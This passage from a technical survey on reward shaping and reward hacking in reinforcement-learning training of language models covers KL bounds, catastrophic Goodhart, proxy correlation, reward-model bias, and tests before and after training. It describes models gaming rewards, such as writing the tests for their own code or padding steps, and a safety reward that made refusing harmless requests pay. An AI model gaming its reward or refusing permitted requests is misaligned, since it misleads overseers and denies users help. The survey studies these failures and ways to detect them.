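PAR kept the model good for longer than ordinary PPO did, which gives developers more time to stop training before quality collapses, but it didn't produce a better model than PPO at its best. According to the paper's abstract, PAR beats its competitors by at least 5 percentage points on this benchmark, but it beats rescaling by 3.8. Small differences mean little here, since PAR's final model beat the checkpoint that the researchers had chosen as its best using other prompts.

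Clipping failed completely even though it limits the score, probably because the limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling rose as training raised the scores. Rescaling did well for one pass but deteriorated during a second, while PAR held up. PAR needed only one reference response per prompt, but a sigmoid of the raw score without a reference did much worse.

PAR's two theorems concern the variance of returns and of updates, and do not address the quality of the resulting policy. Fu, Zhao and colleagues believe that very large scores disrupt PPO's critic. They saw no reward hacking with GRPO, which has no critic, and PAR's advantage with GRPO was slight. They also expect hacking to appear under any method if training goes on long enough.

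### Keeping the order of responses but not of policies

The sigmoid never changes which of two responses scores higher against the same reference, but it can change which of two policies has the higher average score. Suppose the reference response scores 0. One policy always scores 2, and another scores 0 or 5 equally often. The last column instead raises the score to the eighth power, which also keeps the order of these responses.

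| Policy | Average score | Average after the sigmoid | Average after the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 256 |
| 0 or 5 equally often | 2.5 | 0.75 | about 195,000 |

The sigmoid shrinks the difference between 2 and 5 much more than the difference between 0 and 2, so the steady policy moves ahead. The eighth power exaggerates the high score, which puts the risky policy further ahead. Only multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every score, is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of every pair of policies.

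The right order depends on what the developers want. If they want to beat the reference response as often as possible, the sigmoid's order is right, because 0.88 and 0.75 are the predicted win rates. But the order would reverse if the reference response scored 5, because the steady policy would then win only about 5% of comparisons and the risky one 25%. PAR therefore encourages consistency when the policy is ahead of its reference and risk-taking when it is behind.

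In some tasks, extreme outcomes matter and the reward should reflect their size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit. If its developers clip the profits, the agent's reward no longer depends on how large a gain or loss is once it passes the clipping limit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the opposite kind of transformation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and a KL penalty, raising the size of each reward score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With these powers, the training reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, but the model's score from a stronger reward model that was never used in training rose and then collapsed. The transformation kept every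 pair of responses in the same order, so a check of the reward model's rankings would have shown no difference.

### What a KL limit guarantees

The range bound protects the base reward. A limit on KL divergence also protects the developers' real purpose, $r^*$, because it limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can move, including one that nobody can compute. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is $\mathrm{KL}$, then for any quantity between 0 and 1,

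$$\bigl|\,\text{average under the policy} - \text{average under the reference}\,\bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

Mroueh gives the corresponding limit for rewards between $-B$ and $B$, which is $\sqrt{2B^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Subtracting $1/2$ from a quantity between 0 and 1 puts it between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, so $B = 1/2$ and the limit becomes the formula above.

| KL divergence for the whole response | Largest possible change in the average |
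|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 1 (no protection) |

The bound limits improvements as well as losses. A model held to a KL of 0.02 must stay within 10 percentage points of the reference model's accuracy, whether above or below. KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of 0.002 per token reaches 2 after 1,000 tokens, and a long reasoning trace can easily pass the point where the bound stops helping.

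A KL penalty limits the KL only indirectly, and the limit is loose when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is small. For a reward between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty gains at most 1 in reward over the reference. Its penalty cannot exceed that gain, so its KL is at most $1/\beta$. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001 would allow a KL of up to 1,000. Using the square-root bound on the gain instead gives a limit of $1/(2\beta^2)$, so guaranteeing a KL of at most 0.02 this way would take a coefficient of 5.

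*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper bound with an exact formula for the gain in training reward from the best policy under a KL penalty. The gain is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL from the policy to the reference and the KL from the reference to the policy. The formula helps predict how far the training reward can rise, but it doesn't apply to $r^*$.

Training programs also have to estimate KL from sampled text, and they may clip the estimates. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the clipping as a separate source of error. Its bounds include another error term for reward shift, which arises when the policy generates text unlike the text used to train the reward model.

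### Rewards with extreme scores

The square-root bound requires a bounded quantity. For an unbounded score, the guarantee depends on how often the reference model produces extreme values. Mroueh proves a similar square-root limit if extreme scores are at least as rare as in a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that no such limit exists for a heavy-tailed score, one whose chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

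Their construction leaves most of the reference model's behaviour unchanged and makes a few responses with extremely high scores slightly more common. The table shows the construction applied to two score distributions.

| Chance of a score above $t$ | Threshold $t$ | Raised to | KL | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15 |
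| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 1 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy gets ten times the gain for a fraction of the KL by shifting probability to rarer and more extreme responses. With the light tail, each extra point of average score raises the KL by about 1.

Kwa and colleagues write the training reward as true quality plus an error. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed but quality is light-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while its average quality stays at the reference model's level. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and the researchers note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

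They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without limit as developers lower the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. Independence is essential. The best policy weights each response by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, which splits into a factor for quality and a factor for error. If quality and error are independent, the policy favours high quality just as strongly as if quality had been the reward.

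In practice, errors in the reward probably depend on the quality of the response. Even if the error averages zero at every level of quality, the highest rewards may not go to the best responses. In one such example, the error varies widely only among middling responses, so the highest rewards go mostly to middling responses with a large positive error.

The researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open models, and used one of them, Starling, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that would get an extreme score. The highest-scoring text they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would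 require a KL of about 13, and doing so would raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it doesn't rule out more extreme scores.

This failure can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is for a correctness check with a bounded bonus. For unbounded scores, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL does. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average training reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. In their experiments with exaggerated scores, the training reward also agreed more closely with the stronger reward model under Rényi divergence than under KL.

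### Proxies that correlate with quality

These limits treat the training reward as if it might have nothing to do with quality. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the two have a positive correlation $\rho$ under a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Let $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ be the rise in average training reward over the base policy and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ the rise in true reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. They prove that

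$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{train}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. For single responses, it is the average of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy, minus 1.

The proof splits the training reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has variance $1 - \rho^2$. A policy with divergence $\chi^2$ from the base policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so any further gain in training reward must come from the true reward.

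If the correlation is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 0.25, the remainder can account for at most 0.3 standard deviations. When the training reward rises by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.13. If it rises by only 0.2, the true reward could fall by up to 0.13. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same $\chi^2$, even a rise of 0.4 wouldn't rule out a loss in true reward.

Chi-squared divergence rises much more than KL when a policy makes rare behaviour common. Suppose the base policy writes a certain response one time in a million, and training raises that to one in a hundred. The KL is only about 0.08, but $\chi^2$ is about 100. At a correlation of 0.8, the remainder could then account for a rise of 6 standard deviations in the training reward, so the bound would be useless unless the reward had risen by more than that.

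The bound has three practical limitations. Developers can't compute the true reward, so they have to estimate $\rho$ from a sample of careful human ratings or a better reward model. The correlation has to hold under the base policy, not just on some other set of responses. And Laidlaw and colleagues show that in some tasks the lower bound never rises above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards. In those tasks, maximising the bound can avoid a loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

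For agents, the guarantee also depends on what the penalty compares. Slight changes in each action can lead to very different situations many steps later. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing differences in action probabilities can't give a general guarantee of this kind. Their bound is based on differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but differ for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

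Their experiments support this. In a simulation of insulin treatment, where the training reward gave too much weight to cost, penalties on action probabilities never improved on the base policy. Penalising differences in the states visited and actions taken cut the loss in true reward by about a third. They also trained a language model on a small reward model and measured the results with a larger one. The base policy scored 16.4, and training without a penalty reduced that to 9.2. The best KL penalty gave 16.8 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.9, so using a penalty mattered far more than which one they used. They picked the best penalty weights from a range of values, which developers can't do as easily when the true reward is unknown.

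### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also reduce the reward model's errors directly, so that the same amount of drift does less harm. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five open reward models in *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026) and corrected some of their biases without retraining them.

To correct for length, they collected short and long correct solutions to the same school mathematics problems. They took the reward model's internal representation of each solution, a long list of numbers, and subtracted the average for short solutions from the average for long ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that roughly represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of any new response before the final layer computed the score:

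$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1. When the final layer is a simple weighted sum, this amounts to adding a correction to the score in proportion to how wordy the response looks to the reward model.

The method reduced three kinds of bias:

- **Length.** An older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones had the opposite fault and often scored a shorter wrong answer above a long correct one. The correction narrowed the gap in both directions. A fixed length penalty would have made the newer models worse.
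- **Uncertainty.** Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced this effect in all five.
- **Position.** Scores depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options. The correction clearly reduced this in three of the models.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1% before the corrections and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. When the researchers used the method to make the scores better reflect whether a stated confidence was justified, the full correction helped one model greatly but made two others worse, and a half-strength correction avoided the harm.

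The method didn't fix sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to favour a user's correct answer. The representation apparently doesn't separate agreeing with the user from being right.

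Fein and colleagues also found that scores depended on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. They doubt that removing a single direction could fix this, because style is mixed up with content.

They did not train any policy with the corrected reward models. A correction that works on existing responses may fail during policy training, because training could teach the policy to exploit the remaining errors, including the two biases that resisted correction.

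## Testing a reward before training on it

Developers can find many faults in a reward before they train a model on it. Among the tests, scoring existing text takes the least compute and doing short training runs takes the most. These tests can reveal a bad reward but can't prove that a reward is safe, because a model produces far more responses during training than developers can test.

### Scoring stored responses

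The test that takes the least compute uses several stored responses to each prompt, preferably from the model that is about to be trained. Developers score each response with the base reward and the added term separately, then combine the two scores at different weights. At each weight, they count the prompts for which the response with the highest combined score has a lower base reward than the response that ranks first on base reward alone. Forbes and colleagues used a test of this kind to audit step labels.

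The six responses below are invented. The base reward is the share of five required points that a response covers, and the added term is a tone score.

| Response | Base reward | Tone | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at 0.6 | Total at 0.9 | Overtakes A at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09 | – |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
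| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

The last column divides the base reward that a response loses by the tone it gains. B overtakes A at (1.0 − 0.8)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. E overtakes A at 0.67, but it doesn't become the top response until it overtakes B at (0.8 − 0.4)/(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. The top response therefore loses no base reward at weights below 0.5. It loses 0.2 at weights between 0.5 and 0.8, and 0.6 at weights above 0.8. Repeating the calculation for every prompt shows for how many the top response changes below the intended weight, and how much base reward is lost at each change.

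GRPO makes every response with an above-average total more likely, so responses other than the top one matter too. E's total passes the group average at a weight of 0.5, long before E has the highest total. Above a weight of about 0.85, A's total falls below the average, and training would make A, the best response, less likely.

Developers should also count the prompts on which every stored response gets the same base reward, since the added term alone decides the update there. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training a 1-billion-parameter model on short writing tasks, with a hidden reward for using the unrelated word "silver". When the base reward averaged seven checks, on which the model could gradually improve, the word appeared in half of all responses after 77 steps. It reached that level after 47 steps when the base reward was already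 at its maximum, and after 38 when responses had to pass every check, which they almost never did. There is only one figure for each setting, but the results fit the way GRPO calculates updates.

Stored responses may not include an exploit that the model seldom uses. In another of the company's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the hidden reward was for the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of the initial responses and 47.7% by step 100. At the initial rate, a set of 100 stored responses would lack the word about 85% of the time, and developers would need almost 1,900 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The published percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 640, so 0.16% was probably a single response, and the true initial rate is uncertain.

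### Editing good responses

Developers can write some of the missing exploits themselves. They take responses with a high base reward, edit them in ways that shouldn't help, and check whether the total reward rises.

| Edit | Likely fault if the reward rises |
|---|---|
| Repeat a good step or add an empty one | The reward depends on the number of steps |
| Restate the question or cite irrelevant sources | The reward depends on length or on a count |
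| Cut the response off before its answer | Brevity or promising unfinished text is worth more than the answer |
| Praise the user or agree with a mistake in the prompt | The scorer confuses flattery with quality |
| Add "all checks passed" | The judge gives marks for claims of success |

Gao, Xu and colleagues exposed the flaw in summed step scores by adding empty and repeated steps. Both edits are necessary because a reward that averages step scores can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a ten-step solution has nine steps that score 0.7 and one that scores 1, for an average of 0.73. Adding ten empty steps that score 0.3 lowers the average to about 0.52, but adding ten copies of the best step raises it to about 0.87.

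Developers can apply each edit once, then five times, then twenty, to see whether the gain in reward levels off. If it does, they can compare the gain with the base reward at stake, but if it keeps growing, a small weight won't make the term safe. A language model acting as judge can also give the same text different scores, so developers need to score the unedited responses several times to see how large a change must be to exceed this variation.

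This test covers only the exploits developers think of. An edit that raises the reward may produce text the model would almost never write, or it may be a real improvement, as when restating a confusing question makes an answer clearer, so someone has to read a sample of the edited responses.

### Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-*n* sampling uses the reward to search for exploits. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest total reward. Developers increase $n$, read the winning responses and score them on a held-out measure of quality. This reveals rare exploits that a random set of stored responses can miss. With 1,024 samples, the "Tuesday" exploit would have appeared at least once about 81% of the time, and the hidden reward would have favoured the stories that contained it.

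OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a way to get results for many values of $n$ from one pool of samples. Suppose the pool has $N$ responses, ranked from 1 for the lowest total reward to $N$ for the highest. The chance that the response ranked $i$ wins in a random subset of $n$ is

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting each response's base reward by this chance gives the average base reward of the winners. The table shows this calculation for the six invented responses.

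| Samples | Tone weight 0.3 | Tone weight 0.6 | Tone weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At a weight of 0.9, choosing the better of two responses slightly improves the base reward, but choosing from more responses makes it much worse. A developer who tested only $n = 2$ would have approved the shaped reward.

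A common formula for how far selection moves the policy from the original model comes from ranking all possible responses by reward. Let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a single sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$ and the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(n\,u^{n-1})\bigr] = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

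This is about 1.8 at $n = 16$, 5.9 at $n = 1{,}024$ and 10.0 at $n = 60{,}000$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice in $n$ attempts. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

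Ties have a similar effect. If a model is correct 25% of the time and selection uses only a right-or-wrong reward, breaking ties at random, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 4$, about 1.39. If a small tone bonus breaks the ties instead, the winner among 1,024 samples is whichever of the roughly 256 correct ones has the best tone. With a verifiable base reward, the winners at large $n$ therefore mostly show what the added term rewards.

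### How far selection can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when selection starts to do harm. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters. They used its judgements to train smaller reward models, then chose the best of up to 60,000 responses by the smaller models' scores. The gold score of the winners rose at first and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

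$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They had chosen this formula from results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. It reaches its peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, so all the gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak.

They also trained policies with PPO, which needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce either the gain or the later decline. The two methods looked more alike at the same training score, although PPO reached a higher peak in gold score. Developers can therefore preview training better by choosing $n$ so that the winners' average reward, rather than their KL, matches what they expect training to reach. This may require an impractically large $n$. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of about 10 before quality began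 to fall, and best-of-$n$ needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach that KL.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more preference data delayed the harm, but they gave no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship fitted the results for their smallest reward model with an $R^2$ of 0.992, though growth with the logarithm itself fitted almost as well, at 0.990.

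They also proved an upper limit on the gain for an idealised case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. With $M$ comparisons, a KL budget of $K$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in true reward, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of the compared responses that are relevant to a new prompt. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of this limit by only about 10%. Collecting more comparisons is therefore an expensive way to make strong optimisation safe. Their experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, so the rule remains untested on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

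Selection also has to combine scores the same way training will. PURE's step scorer chose good solutions when its scores were combined with a weighting close to the minimum, but training on their sum collapsed. Even with the same formula, a small $n$ can hide differences between scorers, as it did with Gadetsky and colleagues' two.

### Solving a small environment exactly

An agent's most rewarding plan may take many steps and never appear in a sample. Developers can build a small environment with the same reward rules and have a program find the best policy. The program sets every state's value to zero, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action gives, until the values stop changing. Running it with and without the added reward term shows whether the term changes the best actions.

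Suppose an agent has a fixed number of turns. It can make tool calls, each of which earns a bonus $b$, or submit its work, which ends the episode and earns 1 with probability $p$. On the last turn, submitting is worth $p$ on average and another call is worth $b$. Working backwards from there gives two results:

- Any positive bonus makes it best to fill the spare turns with useless calls before submitting.
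- A bonus above $p$ makes it best never to submit.

If completing a task earns a reward of 1, even a bonus of 0.05 is enough to make an agent give up on tasks that it completes less than 5% of the time.

The small environment contains only the loopholes its builders included, and it can't represent a judge's bias toward certain phrases. Solving it exactly also gives the best policy, whereas training may get stuck in a worse one, as the slide-making agent did.

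Running a language model in a small environment can reveal some of those failures. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, simple tasks with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safe performance. Even without training, models earned high visible rewards and did poorly on the hidden measure. Training on the visible reward widened the gap, because the models settled on their existing high-reward strategies before discovering safer ones. Some apparently safe behaviour came from models misunderstanding the task, so a good hidden score also needs checking.

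### Replacing the potential with random numbers

Developers can test a claim that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged by replacing the potential with random numbers and solving the small environment again. The theorem holds for any potential, so the best policy should stay the same. A sensible potential is a weaker test because it gives good endings high scores, which may hide a mistake in the program.

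The range of the random numbers matters. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* tested four potentials in its three-state task, one of them up to 20 times as large as the base reward, and the best policy never changed. The program didn't set the end state's potential to zero, but this error changes the best policy only if that potential is below about −1.70, so none of the four can have had an end value that low.

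If developers drew the end potential uniformly from −10 to 10, about 42% of draws would expose the fault, and at least one of ten draws almost certainly would. Draws between 0 and 1, the range in which the paper asks its language model to give scores, would never expose it. The random numbers should therefore be large, include both positive and negative values, and differ between end states.

For language models, developers can combine this with the earlier test of summing the shaping over several responses to the same prompt. They assign a random potential to each piece of text and run the real reward code on stored responses. Without discounting, the totals should match, even for responses that hit the length limit or contain failed tool calls. The test takes little computing and can reveal a nonzero final potential, a mismatched discount or clipped changes. If training credits individual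 steps, developers should also compare totals from later points in the text, because subtracting the mean step score, for example, passes the test on whole responses but fails it from later points.

Developers can test other claims of invariance, such as the one for the Thinking Reward Model, in the same way. Passing the test doesn't show that the base reward is sound or that the real potential speeds up learning.

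### Repairing rewards after short trial runs

*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study from May 2026, treats a reward written by a language model as code to debug. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for small grid puzzles, such as DoorKey, in which an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained a small agent on each function for 500 episodes with PPO and checked the results automatically. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking. An average reward below 0.1 with a success rate below 10% triggered a warning that the shaping might be too weak.

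The language model then revised the function up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | First version | After repairs | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

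One faulty function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for each forward step, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount of 0.99, collecting 0.02 at every step would add up to as much as 2, twice a goal reward of 1. An exact calculation would have revealed this fault without any training.

The repaired functions did much better on the first two tasks, and extra training doesn't explain the gain. Agents trained with the first versions for the same total number of episodes reached only 57.9% on DoorKey. But only the repair prompts listed common mistakes. When the researchers provided that advice and a full description of the environment from the start, repairs produced no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons, covering three language models and two tasks. With the best of three functions, chosen in a short trial, agents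 reached 92.3% on DoorKey, which was not distinguishable over ten runs from the result with repairs. Measuring real success in a trial may therefore matter more than the warnings do.

The warnings also gave false alarms. In a smaller test with three runs, removing the hacking warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. On simulated walking and running tasks, which have no success measure, the program recorded every success rate as zero, so the warning appeared every time and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The study covers small agents with clear goals, not training on human preferences.

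### Predicting when hacking will take over

A short trial can also end before hacking begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in 325 training runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting the model write the function that tests its own code. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, rarer words did take longer to spread, but those runs shared one prompt and one training setup, whereas the *SimHack* runs differed in model, learning rate, problem order and number of samples.

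For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and any other response. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for those problems and others using rules learned from real runs. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of hacking for eight new setups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each setup.

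The researchers then used the simulator to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems or sampling more responses per problem tended to make hacking dominant sooner.

The method needs real training runs on problems from the same set and a program that detects the hack. With these, the method can predict when a known hack will spread, but it can't find new ones.

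## Testing during and after training

The most direct test of an added reward is to train a model with and without it, then compare the results on a held-out measure. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, settings and random seeds, so that the added reward is the only planned difference. Developers should log each reward separately, before applying weights or normalisation, because a rise in one can hide a fall in another in the total.

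Another control run can show whether the shaping term's content matters by shuffling its scores among the responses in each group. This preserves the scores' spread but breaks their link to the text. If the shuffled version has the same effect, the cause is the extra noise or the changed size of the updates. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) cites experiments in which even random rewards raised some Qwen models' mathematics scores.

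One run per condition isn't enough, since the same gated brevity bonus can ruin accuracy under one seed and not another. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained four or five models per condition. They point out that pooling responses from several runs can understate how much the runs differ, so they also used a permutation test that treats each run as a single observation. The test reassigns the runs' condition labels in every possible way and counts how often the difference between conditions is at least as large as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 0.33 with two runs per condition, 0.10 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.008 with five, so a developer needs at least four runs per condition to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

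When several terms change at once, developers also need runs with each pair of terms. If $Q$ is the held-out score, the interaction between terms A and B is

$$Q_{AB} - Q_A - Q_B + Q_0,$$

where $Q_0$ is the score with neither term. Suppose accuracy is 80% with neither term, 79% with either one and 70% with both. The interaction is −8 points, which tests of the separate terms would miss. Interactions are also harder to measure. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, four seeds per condition give a standard error of about 1.4 points for the effect of one term and 2 points for an interaction.

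Testing pairs can still miss a problem that needs three terms, as in the earlier example where a flattering answer won only when all three new rewards were present. Developers therefore also need to test the full combination, which they should do anyway because it is what they will release. With six terms, testing none, each one alone, each pair and all six takes 23 conditions. A smaller design takes eight: none, all six, and all six with each term left out in turn. It shows which removals fix a fault in the full combination, but not which pairs cause it.

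### What a clean sample rules out

If a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of its responses, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $n = 1{,}000$ and $p$ is about 0.3%, so a developer who finds no cases in 1,000 responses can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At a million responses a day, a rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 cases daily. The upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses with no misbehavior.

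Even the 0.3% limit assumes that the detector finds every case. If it finds only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The limit also assumes that the responses are independent. If the behaviour depends mainly on the prompt, ten responses to each of 100 prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 responses, and the limit for 100 clean responses is about 3%.

Rare settings need their own samples. If 2.5% of conversations use a particular personality setting, a random sample of 1,000 responses contains about 25 from that setting. Even if none of those 25 shows the failure, the failure rate within that setting could still be 11%.

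### When the reward rises faster than quality

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between reward and quality in models that read images and text. They fine-tuned each model on examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning. They used a much larger model to check each response for reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless request.

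They report two failure rates. The reward hacking rate is the share of all the trained model's responses that the judge called hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among responses that earned more training reward than the starting model's response to the same question. Suppose 30 of 100 responses are hacks, and 40 of the 100 earned more reward than the starting model's responses, including 20 of the hacks. The two rates are then 30% and 50%. The higher second rate means hacks are more common among the responses that gained reward than among all responses.

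Yao and colleagues found this pattern under several rewards and concluded that training creates new failures. The second rate doesn't quite establish this, because it may include questions on which the starting model also failed. A developer can find out by counting the questions on which only the trained model fails.

On questions about charts, a reward for format alone produced a 4.7-fold gain in reward but only a 1.1-fold gain in accuracy. The ratios exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since accuracy that starts at 50% can at most double, but the reward curve was clearly a poor indicator of accuracy.

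On safety questions, the simplest reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering it. For a harmless request, it gave 1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing. Refusing therefore earns more on average when the chance that a request is risky exceeds one third. About 36% of the training requests were risky, so a model that couldn't tell risky requests from harmless ones would earn the most by refusing everything. The reward also deducted 0.01 per word, so a refusal 100 words shorter than the answer earns more on average when the chance of risk exceeds 22%. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the reward hacking rate was 42.6%.

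A second version of the reward lowered these amounts and added points for words shared with a reference answer, which reduced hacking considerably. The third version used keyword checks to add points for naming things visible in the image and to penalize unsupported words. With this version, hacking increased again at every model size.

| Parameters | Hacking without the evidence terms | Hacking with them |
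|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

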